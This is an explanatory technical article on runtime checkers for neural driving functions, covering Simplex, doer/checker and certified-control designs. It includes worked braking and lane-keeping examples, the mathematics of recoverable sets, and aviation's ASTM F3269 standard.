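# Runtime checkers for learned driving functions: Simplex, doer/checker and runtime assurance designs

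## What a runtime checker does for a learned driving function

A runtime checker in an automated vehicle examines each movement a neural network proposes and allows, alters or blocks it. When the checker blocks a proposal, a simpler fallback controller takes over and usually brakes. Engineers often call the network and its checker a doer/checker pair. The wider approach, called runtime assurance, keeps a system safe by monitoring and limiting an unverified component while it operates, instead of proving that component correct beforehand.

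### What the network takes in and puts out

A learned driving function is trained software that proposes how the car should move. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) is a large recent example. It takes in four recent frames from each of six cameras and a record of the car's motion. It outputs 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, each with a position and orientation. The model has about 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and in NVIDIA's own measurement it filled most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. It is a tool for developing driving software in the cloud, and a network that runs in a car has to be much smaller or much better compressed.

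Older designs use separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and turn that path into steering and braking. Each module has a clear job, and engineers can usually tell which one failed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weak points are the interfaces between modules, because the planner works from an abstraction that leaves out some of what the sensors recorded. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't show which way the person is looking.

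An end-to-end policy maps sensor data to a trajectory or a control command through one jointly trained network. Many current policies keep an internal overhead map of the scene or a list of nearby objects, but training shapes the whole network around the final driving behaviour, which makes failures harder to trace. For a checker, the form of the output matters more than the architecture. Guan and colleagues point out that raw steering and throttle commands are difficult to constrain, whereas software can check a trajectory against road edges, obstacles and comfort limits before the car follows it.

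### Why neither testing nor proof settles the matter

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes (Quartz, 2026). This is strong evidence about one fleet on the pre-mapped city roads it serves, but weaker evidence about the rarest events. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, testers would have to drive about 6.62 billion km to show an improvement at the 5% significance level. Waymo's total is about a twentieth of that, though on a different sort of road.

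With fewer miles, it is harder to draw conclusions about rare crashes. In its June 2026 safety update, Waymo estimated that a typical human driver would have had roughly 1.2 serious-injury crashes over the 5.4 million miles its fleet drove in Atlanta. If such crashes occur at random, a fleet no safer than that driver would still have none over that distance about 30% of the time. Waymo's Atlanta results for more common crashes, such as those that set off an airbag, are statistically significant.

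Formal verification tries to prove that a stated property of a network's output holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs the network has never been given. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the obstacles. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values and zeroes the rest, the problem is NP-complete, and a verifier that always reaches an answer may need exponential time. Faster methods compute a range that the output cannot leave. They never certify a false property, but they may return "unknown" for a true one, and they need a lot of memory.

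Small driving networks can be verified. Ghalan and colleagues trained four steering networks for two simulated roads, the largest with 101,888 ReLU units, and held the speed at 20 mph so that they only had to verify steering. They then bounded the steering error for every blend between a clear image and a degraded image from the same spot. For one network, trained only in clear weather, the error averaged along the route was 0.69 of the tolerance at full fog but 1.01 at a 41% blend. An analysis of the full-fog images alone would have passed this network, which left its lane on every foggy lap. Checking the blends is therefore useful, but the proof covers only blends of two rendered images. The method did not work for rain, because the simulator draws it at random.

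Larger models are difficult to verify both because of their scale and because someone must specify the property to be verified, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Safety requirements concern objects, distances and rules of the road, but the network receives pixels, and nobody has a mathematical description of which images contain a pedestrian.

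### One control cycle

Testing and formal verification are forms of design-time assurance, which produces evidence before the car sets off. Runtime assurance does part of this work during the drive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as separating the enforcement of safety from all the controller's other aims. The checker does not need an account of how the network reached its proposal, and engineers can retrain the network without verifying the checker again. The paper adds that the method should raise confidence in a system whose main controller is already fairly trustworthy, but cannot replace that trust.

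The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, here the learned driving function, with a verified fallback controller and verified logic that switches between them. Many times a second, the car goes through the same sequence:

1. Sense. Cameras and other sensors update the estimate of the car's speed and position and of what surrounds it.
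2. Propose. The learned driving function puts out a trajectory or a command.
3. Check. The checker works out whether the car could still be kept safe after carrying out the next piece of that proposal.
4. Execute or fall back. If it could, the proposal goes to the steering, motor and brakes. If not, the fallback controller's command goes there instead.

The second step can be slow. An earlier NVIDIA model, Alpamayo 1, took about 0.70 seconds to produce one trajectory, until *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the time to 0.16 seconds. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car travels about 14 metres in 0.70 seconds and 3 metres in 0.16. The delay also varies, because the software and processors that run neural networks are designed for good average speed, with few guarantees about the worst case. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues therefore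 put the network in one isolated partition of a chip and keep sensing, actuation, the checker and the fallback controller in another. The switching mechanism then handles late proposals as well as bad ones.

Control also has to return to the network at some point. In a latched design, the fallback controller keeps driving until a specified release condition is met, such as the car being at rest. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the state allows. Returning control too readily makes the car switch back and forth between controllers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, lists rules for returning control as a requirement for safe switching, along with enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching.

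### A car approaches a stopped lorry

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry in its lane, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Ignoring delays, the car needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop.

The safe set contains the states that count as not harmful, which here means every combination of speed and gap in which the car has not touched the lorry. That is too generous a standard for a checker. With 30 metres left at 20 metres per second the car is still in the safe set, yet full braking from there ends with an impact at 10 metres per second. The checker works instead with the recoverable set: the states from which the fallback controller can keep the car in the safe set from then on. At 20 metres per second these are the states with a gap of more than 40 metres; at 10 metres per second, 10 metres will do. (Readers who turn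 to the literature should watch the words. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and keep "safe set" for the recoverable one.)

Suppose the gap is 45 metres, the cycle is a tenth of a second, and the network, having failed to detect the lorry, proposes to hold its speed. After one cycle the gap would be 43 metres. The car could still stop in that distance, so the checker accepts. It also accepts the next proposal, which leaves 41 metres. The one after that would leave 39 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the checker rejects it. The fallback controller brakes at once and the car stops with a metre to spare. Real switching conditions follow the same logic but add margins for delay and error.

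A safety filter intervenes more gently by replacing the unsafe command with the nearest safe one. At 41 metres, it would command roughly half of full braking in that cycle and more in the following cycles. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with switching, though it uses the term "safety filter" for both. Switching leaves the main controller alone for longest, but the ride can be jerky when that controller repeatedly drives the car towards the safety boundary. Choosing the nearest safe command gives smoother corrections but requires solving an optimisation problem in every cycle.

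The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller and the road conditions. If rain halves the available braking, the 40 metres become 80. If the fallback controller can also steer into an empty lane, some states with a gap of 30 metres become recoverable.

### What the guarantee depends on

The safety argument is by induction. The car starts in a recoverable state, and the checker accepts a proposal only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the fallback controller drives, and from a recoverable state it can, by definition, keep the car in the safe set. The car therefore never hits the lorry, however long it drives and whatever the network proposes. The learned driving function can be as large and opaque as its makers like, because the argument does not depend on how it works.

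The argument holds only if the lorry is where the sensors place it and stays there, the tyres grip well enough for the assumed braking, the brakes respond in time, and the computer that runs the checker works. Every guarantee in this field likewise rules out a harm only if its assumptions hold. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is no longer valid where the real car departs significantly from the model. Zheng and colleagues describe the case that matters most on a road: if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the scene description, all later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that does not exist. When one condition, such as fog on a shared camera, defeats both the driving function and the checker, engineers call this a common-cause failure.

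The second half of the formula is as narrow as the first, because "this harm" means only the harm that somebody wrote into the safe set. A car that brakes for the lorry as designed may still be struck from behind, and this would not make the proof wrong. The proof also doesn't cover unnecessary interventions, in which the checker overrides a proposal that would have been safe. Designers can weaken an assumption, for instance by allowing for poorer grip, but the recoverable set then shrinks and the checker intervenes more often.

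### Who drives after the checker steps in

In driver assistance a human supervises throughout, so a checker that detects a fault can sound a warning, switch the function off and let the driver take over. Systems that respond to a fault by shutting off are called fail-silent. But people need roughly 1.5 seconds to react to a surprise, a figure Ghalan and colleagues take from research on drivers, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time. In the lorry example, a warning at the last recoverable moment would come too late, so even an assisted car needs automatic emergency braking.

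In driverless operation nobody supervises the system, and the car may be empty, so shutting the system off would leave a moving vehicle with no driver. The system has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep performing a needed function after a fault. Here that function is steering and braking until the car has stopped somewhere acceptable. The fallback controller then needs its own working sensors, power and actuators, and somewhere to stop. Systems that let the driver look away but require them to take over on request fall between supervised and driverless operation, and they must keep driving until the driver takes over.

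### Where designers disagree

Some engineers think a small verified checker is enough, because the safety argument depends only on the checker, the fallback controller and a list of assumptions. Others reply that judging a trajectory in real traffic takes about as much understanding as producing one, so the checker must be as capable as the driving function. A third group would drop the independent checker and rely on a single learned system, using its training to make it safe and testing to provide evidence that it is.

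Much of the dispute is about perception and prediction, namely what a checker can detect when the network has missed something and what the checker must assume about other road users. The rest is about whether a safe fallback is always available, what problems wrong interventions cause, whether guardrails make end-to-end policies safer in tests, and what the safety standards for road vehicles allow.

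## The case for a small verified checker

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls his approach to safety-critical software "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers thoroughly verify a small amount of simple software and design the system so that errors in the complex software don't cause harm. Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, who founded the vehicle-safety company Edge Case Research, have argued for the same arrangement in automated vehicles, which they call doer/checker. The simple checker needs the strongest evidence of correctness, while the complex doer can contain a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

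The amount of software matters because thorough verification takes so much work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its proof ran to about 200,000 hand-written lines and took 25 to 30 person-years.

One alternative is to build several complex versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that such diversity makes software robust, and examined how reliability depends on complexity and development resources. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, gives the usual reliability function, R(t) = e^(−λt), which is the probability that a system with failure rate λ works without failure for a time t. Suppose that λ is proportional to a program's complexity and inversely proportional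 to the effort engineers put into it. If one complex program has λt = 0.1, it works without failure with probability 0.90. Three versions with a third of the effort each have λt = 0.3 and a probability of 0.74, and the probability that a majority of them work is 0.83, even if their failures are independent. A component a tenth as complex, also with a third of the effort, has a probability of 0.97. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why engineers with a limited budget can make a simple component more reliable than a complex one.

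### Sha's sorting example

Sorting a list correctly means putting the items in order without losing, adding or changing any. Doing it quickly is desirable but not critical. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, supposes that engineers have verified BubbleSort, a slow and simple method, but cannot verify a much faster program. They can still use the fast one safely:

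1. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, so a fault in the fast program cannot damage BubbleSort.
2. The fast program can touch the list only through a small verified object, which lets it rearrange items but not alter, add or delete them.
3. A timer limits how long the fast program may take.
4. When the fast program finishes, the verified object goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it is, the system outputs it. If it isn't, or if time runs out, BubbleSort sorts the items.

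For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while BubbleSort may need about 500 billion. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could do the sorting. The worst-case time is the timer's limit plus the time BubbleSort needs, so the system also has a guaranteed minimum speed.

Nobody can say in general whether a steering command is correct, so a checker cannot verify one the way it verifies that a list is in order. However, it can often predict the state the command would lead to. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest. A poor command can therefore get through, as long as the simple controller could still recover from its effects. The same reasoning applies to a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the button correctly,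 so the pump has to be safe however the patient presses it.

### From factory upgrades to the Boeing 777

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial control software without stopping the plant. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had improved a process on a pilot plant. The line manager did not want the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not make such upgrades safe and effective. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails.

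The Simplex designers instead used what they called analytic redundancy, in which two controllers may behave differently as long as both meet the same requirements. An aircraft's oxygen masks, for example, are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin, but either will keep the passengers alive. To demonstrate the idea, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it ran and add any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues later applied the architecture to a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors (*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, 1998).

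Sha's best-known example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller, which Boeing developed for this aircraft, gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While in control, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states from which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

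The main reason to trust the 747's control laws as the simple part is their long service, rather than a formal proof. Sha measures a program's complexity by the number of states that somebody still has to check. By this measure, a program that engineers have already verified and can reuse unchanged has no complexity, however long it is. A car's fallback controller with few lines of code but no track record is therefore not simple in the way the 747's control laws are.

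### Three conditions

Sha's argument depends on protection, timeliness and a simple part that works. Protection means that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the checker, the fallback controller or the software that connects them. In the 1995 version of Simplex, each subsystem ran in its own area of memory. All communication with the rest of the system, possibly including the actuators, went through a trusted "safety unit", which could shut out a malfunctioning controller.

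Timeliness means that the simple components always meet their deadlines. A faulty program can do harm just by using up processor time, so Sha and colleagues proposed either metering each program's use or giving the safety unit higher priority. Nesti and colleagues' isolated chip partitions serve both purposes in a modern car computer.

Finally, the simple part has to function correctly despite every fault in a stated fault model. Engineers must list these faults, such as "any software error in the learned driving function" or "the loss of one computer", and the guarantee covers only those. Jackson and colleagues add that the claim of isolation also needs evidence. Drawing a box around the checker in a diagram does not show that nothing outside the box can affect it.

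### A switching condition with delays

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. With no delays, it would need 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. A checker that switched at 33.3 metres would be too late, because it makes a decision only once per cycle and the brakes do not respond immediately. The designer has to add up the worst case, starting from the moment the checker accepts a proposal:

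1. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the checker cannot intervene again until the cycle ends. At worst, the learned driving function accelerates at 2 metres per second squared throughout. The car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second.
2. Switching to the fallback controller and building up brake pressure takes 0.2 seconds, during which the speed stays constant. The car travels 20.2 × 0.2 = 4.04 metres.
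3. Braking from 20.2 metres per second takes 20.2²/(2 × 6) = 34.0 metres.

The total is about 40 metres, and the checker should accept the proposal only if the gap is larger. For a speed v, cycle T, worst-case acceleration a, delay τ and braking b, the condition is:

gap > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)τ + (v + aT)²/2b

Suppose the network keeps the car's speed constant, as in the lorry example, and the checker first rejects a proposal at 39 metres. The car then covers 4 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, and stops with 1.7 metres to spare.

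The checker needs two measurements, four constants and a few lines of arithmetic, so its code is very easy to verify. The constants are harder to justify. For instance, if the motor kept accelerating during the delay, the car would need another 1.4 metres.

This formula covers straight-line movement towards one fixed object. With steering, curved roads and disturbances, few systems have such a simple formula for stopping distance, so engineers use more general methods to describe the recoverable set.

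### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function, V, assigns a number to each state, much like stored energy. According to *Finding Lyapunov function and region of attraction using convex optimization* (Li, 2025), V must be zero at the target state and positive everywhere else in the region, and it must never increase as the system moves. So if V starts at or below some level c, it stays at or below c. The states with V ≤ c form a level set, and if this set lies inside the safety limits, the controller can keep the system within those limits from any state in the set.

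Take a fallback controller that steers a car back to the centre of its lane. Let y be the car's distance from the centre in metres and w its sideways speed in metres per second, and suppose the controller commands a sideways acceleration of −y − w. For the function V = y² + w², the rate of change is

dV/dt = 2yw + 2w(−y − w) = −2w²

which is never positive. If the car may stray at most 0.5 metres from the centre, the designer can set c at 0.5² = 0.25. The level set is then a disc that touches the limits without crossing them. The checker predicts y and w at the end of the next cycle and accepts the proposal if y² + w² ≤ 0.25. For a car 0.3 metres off centre, it allows a sideways speed of up to 0.4 metres per second. The designer must also confirm that the tyres can deliver what the controller commands. Inside this disc the sideways acceleration never exceeds about 0.7 metres per second squared,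 which is gentle.

The check is quick because most of the work happens at design time, but it rejects some safe states. If the car is 0.3 metres off centre and already drifting back at 0.45 metres per second, V is 0.29 and the checker intervenes, although the fallback controller would bring the car back without getting near the limit. A better-shaped function would reduce these unnecessary interventions.

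Finding a good function by hand is difficult for larger models. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) uses convex optimisation, which computers can do reliably, to find a set and its controller together. The set is an ellipsoid, which keeps the computation manageable when there are many variables, and the design allows for disturbances up to a fixed size. The filter mixes the two controllers' commands according to how close the state is to the edge of the set, instead of switching abruptly between them.

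### Reachability computed while driving

A Lyapunov function shows that the fallback controller drives the system towards a target. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is more than safety requires, because the state only has to stay within the safe set. Reachability analysis tests this more directly by calculating every state the car could reach from its present one, given the uncertainty in the measurements and the model.

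In the braking example, suppose the sensors measure the gap as 44 metres, give or take 1 metre, and the speed as 20 metres per second, give or take 0.5. The checker assumes the shortest possible gap, 43 metres, and the highest possible speed, 20.5 metres per second. The car then travels 41.9 metres during one cycle of acceleration, the delay and full braking. It stops 1.1 metres short of the obstacle, so the checker accepts the acceleration. For systems with steering, the software represents the possible states as a series of simple shapes, each large enough to contain every path the car might take.

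The calculation has to include the fallback controller. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) describe a popular shortcut, which is to predict only what the unverified controller will do and switch if the prediction is unsafe. They show with counterexamples that this is not safe. A checker that looked one second ahead in this way would let a car hold 20 metres per second until an obstacle was 20 metres away, when it could no longer stop in time. The switch has to happen at the edge of the recoverable set, although Miller and colleagues also show that this rule can exclude some safe uses of the unverified controller.

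A prediction of a few seconds supports a guarantee without a time limit only if it ends in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. A braking car meets this condition if it stops in front of a fixed obstacle. For a car that has to keep moving, the software must show that the predicted states return to a set already known to be recoverable. It often can't show this, because the simple shapes used to enclose the predicted states are slightly too large and the excess builds up over time.

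Combining calculations done in advance with calculations done during the drive can let the unverified controller stay in charge for longer. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) developed a reachability calculation that runs while the system operates. On a model of an inverted pendulum with limited motor power, the usable region was 227% larger than with an earlier method.

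In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) go further by letting the recoverable set grow during use. When the unverified controller proposes an action that would take the system outside the set, the fallback controller takes over. The software then analyses the state it has just avoided. If it can prove that the fallback controller could have recovered from that state, it adds the state to the set and no longer intervenes there. If it can't, it looks for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set, and adds that sequence to the fallback controller. The team tested this on a simulated racing car and other systems.

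The checker has to finish its calculation within the control cycle. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* presents an algorithm with a proven limit on its running time, which adjusts its precision to the time left. The smallest such limit on an Infineon XMC4500, a small industrial microprocessor, was 32.861 milliseconds. That would take up about a third of a 0.1-second cycle, and accounting for traffic would make the calculation larger.

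### Control barrier functions

Both methods so far lead to a yes-or-no decision about a proposal. Control barrier functions are a way to build a safety filter instead. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The state can move quickly towards the edge when h is large, but the permitted speed shrinks as h does, and h is not allowed to decrease at the edge.

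Write the car's motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u the command, f the motion that would happen anyway and g the effect of the command. If the learned driving function proposes u_des, the filter sends the actuators the command u_act that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the commands u that the car can carry out, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt, written to show how it depends on the command u. Because it is linear in u, a computer can usually solve the problem in a fraction of a cycle.

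For the braking car, u is the acceleration, d is the gap, and h = d − v²/2b is the distance left over after a full stop. Ignoring delays, the constraint simplifies to

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With v = 20, b = 6 and γ = 1, h is 26.7 at 60 metres, and the car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. At 40 metres, h is 6.7 and the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. At 33.3 metres, h is zero and the car must brake fully, at 6 metres per second squared. If the network is already braking hard enough, the filter passes its command through unchanged. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

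The function h should include the stopping distance as well as the gap d. With h = d − v²/2b, some command always satisfies the constraint, because h accounts for how hard the car can brake. With h = d, the command does not appear in the inequality, because braking changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards. The filter would then have nothing to adjust until the car was going too fast to stop. The inequality must also hold at every instant, but software acts only once per cycle, so a real design needs an extra margin.

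Hobbs and colleagues list barrier functions among the reasons runtime assurance is growing more popular. But Miller and colleagues point out that barrier functions can be hard to construct when designers don't know the unsafe sets in advance. On a public road, the unsafe set changes whenever another vehicle moves.

### The doer/checker pair

The usual doer/checker design for driving differs from Simplex, though people often use the two names interchangeably. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe one such design in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, under its other name, commander/monitor. The commander processes sensor data, works out where the road is free and plans a trajectory. The monitor has its own sensor processing, which should be simpler and safer than the commander's, and makes its own map of free space. A final checking component passes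 the trajectory to the actuators only if it lies entirely inside the monitor's free space. Otherwise the component sends nothing, and a backup system has to take over.

A Simplex switch tests a predicted state against a recoverable set that engineers have computed for one particular fallback controller. The doer/checker monitor contains no controller and tests a planned path against a picture of the surroundings. The safety argument for Simplex therefore rests mainly on the mathematics of how the car moves under the fallback controller. The argument for a doer/checker pair depends mainly on the monitor being right when the commander is wrong, so designers try to ensure that no single fault reaches both. Mehmed and colleagues place the commander, the monitor's perception and the final check in three separate regions, and assume that these fail independently and that only one fails at a time.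 A doer/checker design also needs a stopping condition, because a path can lie entirely in free space and still bring the car too close to something at too high a speed.

The two maps will never agree exactly. If the monitor draws a larger box around a parked car than the commander does, it may reject a good path around it. Mehmed and colleagues deal with this by sending the monitor's map to the commander, which then plans only where both maps show free space. A faulty monitor map can shrink this space but cannot add any that the commander considers occupied. This sacrifices some comfort, since the car may take a wider path than necessary.

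They verified the arrangement with a model checker, a program that explores the possible behaviours of a system. It used k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first k steps and that any k good steps in a row lead to another good one. They proved that, with at most one failure in the basic pair, the car gets the trajectory that a perfect system would produce, no trajectory, or a different trajectory that a faulty commander produced and a healthy monitor approved. An expert wrote the model and proof in less than a month, and the computer checked them in seconds. The model is small because it leaves out what free space is and how to test a trajectory against it, so the proof shows that the components fit together correctly but not that the monitor will detect a pedestrian.

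### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues first considered giving a monitor its own simplified perception, but concluded that this would not work. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional design can achieve only two of these goals. For example, in snow, a lidar (a laser range sensor) detects reflections from snowflakes. A crude monitor that ignores these reflections may also ignore a motorcycle, while a stricter one will brake for snow. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

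Certified control avoids this by making the driving function supply evidence that its proposal is safe. Finding the evidence may take sophisticated software, but checking it can be easy, as with the sorted list. For each proposal, the main controller assembles a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them, such as where the lane lines are. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot forge them.

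In the main example, the car proposes to continue straight ahead. Each lidar point shows that there was a clear line from the sensor to the place where the beam reflected. The controller removes the points that it takes for snow and submits the rest. The monitor then checks that:

- every point is at least a stopping distance away;
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane;
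- the gaps between neighbouring points stay below a set size.

If all of this is true, any obstacle closer than the stopping distance must be narrower or shorter than the largest permitted gap. The monitor needs no information about snow. If the controller wrongly removes the points on a fallen branch, it leaves a hole in the evidence and the monitor rejects the certificate. In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches, the monitor accepted the certificate when the controller removed the confetti points and rejected it when the controller removed the cable points.

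The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the team proved by hand that it performs the check correctly. They used an automated solver to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points. The controller had 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many, but 2,064 of those are in two general-purpose libraries. The comparison is still reasonable, because a monitor that filtered snow itself would have to rely on that library code, but we can infer little from it about the ratio in a production car.

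The certificate's settings determine which obstacles it can rule out. *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the work by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives settings that rule out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. These settings would detect a car but not a motorcycle. Ruling out narrower obstacles would require smaller gaps between lidar points, and so more points and more time. Lidar also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

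Chow and colleagues also tried certificates for lane markings, with weaker results. The controller submits a camera image and two curves, and the monitor checks that the curves are parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with bright edges in the image. It rejected one genuine lane because the paint had faded. To exclude stripes of sunlight on a barrier, the researchers added lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. But the software that locates the ground supplied no evidence of its own, so they had to return it to the set of trusted components. The method suits physical obstacles better than lane lines, whose meaning is a matter of convention.

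Requiring a certificate also adds a cause of unnecessary stops, since a bug may prevent the controller from justifying a safe action. Jackson and colleagues assume that designers can give a logical argument for what their controller does, and they see end-to-end learning as a departure from this. An end-to-end policy would need an extra output, or a separate module, to select the evidence. The monitor's check would not depend on how the evidence was selected, but developers would have to build the selection method and make it succeed nearly all the time.

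### What the proof covers and what it takes as given

As in the lorry example, the proof for the braking car holds whatever the network proposes, even if the proposal results from a bug, bad training data or an attack on the network. Testing alone could not provide a guarantee that covers every possible proposal.

The proof takes for granted that the fallback controller does what its designers say. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex simply assume a verified fallback controller and correct switching logic, and warn that the safety guarantees are lost if nobody carries out the verification. (Black-Box Simplex, a later variant, tries to manage without a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance.)

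The proof also assumes that the car still behaves like the model. Simplex was designed to handle faulty software. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system moves, and the original switching condition may then be wrong. A burst tyre or a leaking brake line would be such a failure.

The checker also depends on an accurate measurement or estimate of the state. An inverted pendulum has sensors that measure its angle directly, whereas the gap to an obstacle usually comes from software that interprets images or lidar data. Jackson and colleagues point out that in the standard Simplex design this software sits outside the checker, so the proof has to assume that it works correctly. Even certified control relies on the sensors, the actuators and the low-level controller. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*,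 describes model cars in a laboratory that were colliding because the camera system sometimes reported their positions wrongly. She applied Simplex to the camera system, which then reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and gave a level of confidence, so that a car could stop when its position was uncertain.

Finally, the checker's constants have to be right. Suppose the checker in the braking example assumes 6 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and the tyres can manage only 3. The car would need about 74 metres to stop, yet the checker would accept the network's proposal at 41 metres. It would reject the next one at 39 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at nearly 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h, even though the checker's code worked as specified.

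## The case from aviation

Aviation offers the strongest precedent for a small verified checker. The industry has had a standard for the design since 2017, and US Air Force F-16s have carried a working example for more than a decade.

The current edition of ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies runtime assurance to software that has not been verified to aviation standards.

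### Why aviation wanted another route

Aircraft makers normally rely on design-time assurance for each item of software and hardware. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why neural networks fit this process badly. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests exercised, because any code left over might do something nobody intended. This measurement reveals little about a neural network, because its code is mostly repeated arithmetic that a few tests will exercise almost completely, and nobody can trace its behaviour to particular requirements.

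ASTM calls such software a complex function. The term covers anything that has not gone through the accepted aviation processes, including off-the-shelf products. ASTM gives the example of automotive components, which may have a long service record but lack the evidence that aviation requires. Runtime assurance can replace or supplement design-time assurance for these functions. It should also let developers update them after certification without reopening much of the approval.

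### Four components around the complex function

Like Simplex, ASTM's design has a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, which correspond to a car's fallback controller. The monitor may watch the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. ASTM adds an input manager, which rejects or marks out-of-range readings and compares independent measurements using models of how the aircraft behaves. The monitor and recovery functions may use only data from the input manager, whereas the Simplex proof assumes that the measured state is correct.

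All four components must be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence of rigorous development, but the complex function need not be. The designer decides how much rigour is enough by working out what could happen if the complex function failed. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the 2021 edition, which they helped to write. If the complex function does a job that would normally call for level A, the strictest design assurance level in aviation, the components around it need level A as well. Carmakers have a comparable scale, the automotive safety integrity levels. A recovery function may perform less well than the complex function, but it must be safe wherever the complex function operates.

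Runtime assurance saves effort only if the monitor and the recovery functions are easier to verify than the function they protect against. Cofer lists this as a potential problem, asking whether engineers can build such monitors and recovery functions.

### Limits and coverage

The designer sets two limits, the predefined bounds and the trigger threshold. The predefined bounds enclose the acceptable states, and the runtime assurance system has failed if the aircraft leaves them. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds and marks where the monitor hands control to a recovery function. In the terms used for cars, the bounds are the edge of the safe set, and the threshold should be no further out than the edge of the recoverable set. For the braking car with delays, the bound is a gap of zero, and the threshold is a gap of about 40 metres at 20 metres per second. ASTM requires designers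 to account for all the time between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

Once the aircraft has crossed the threshold, the recovery function may bring it back, and the complex function can then resume control. The recovery function may instead stay in control indefinitely while keeping the aircraft within the bounds, much as a car might stop and wait for help. If it can do neither, the system has failed.

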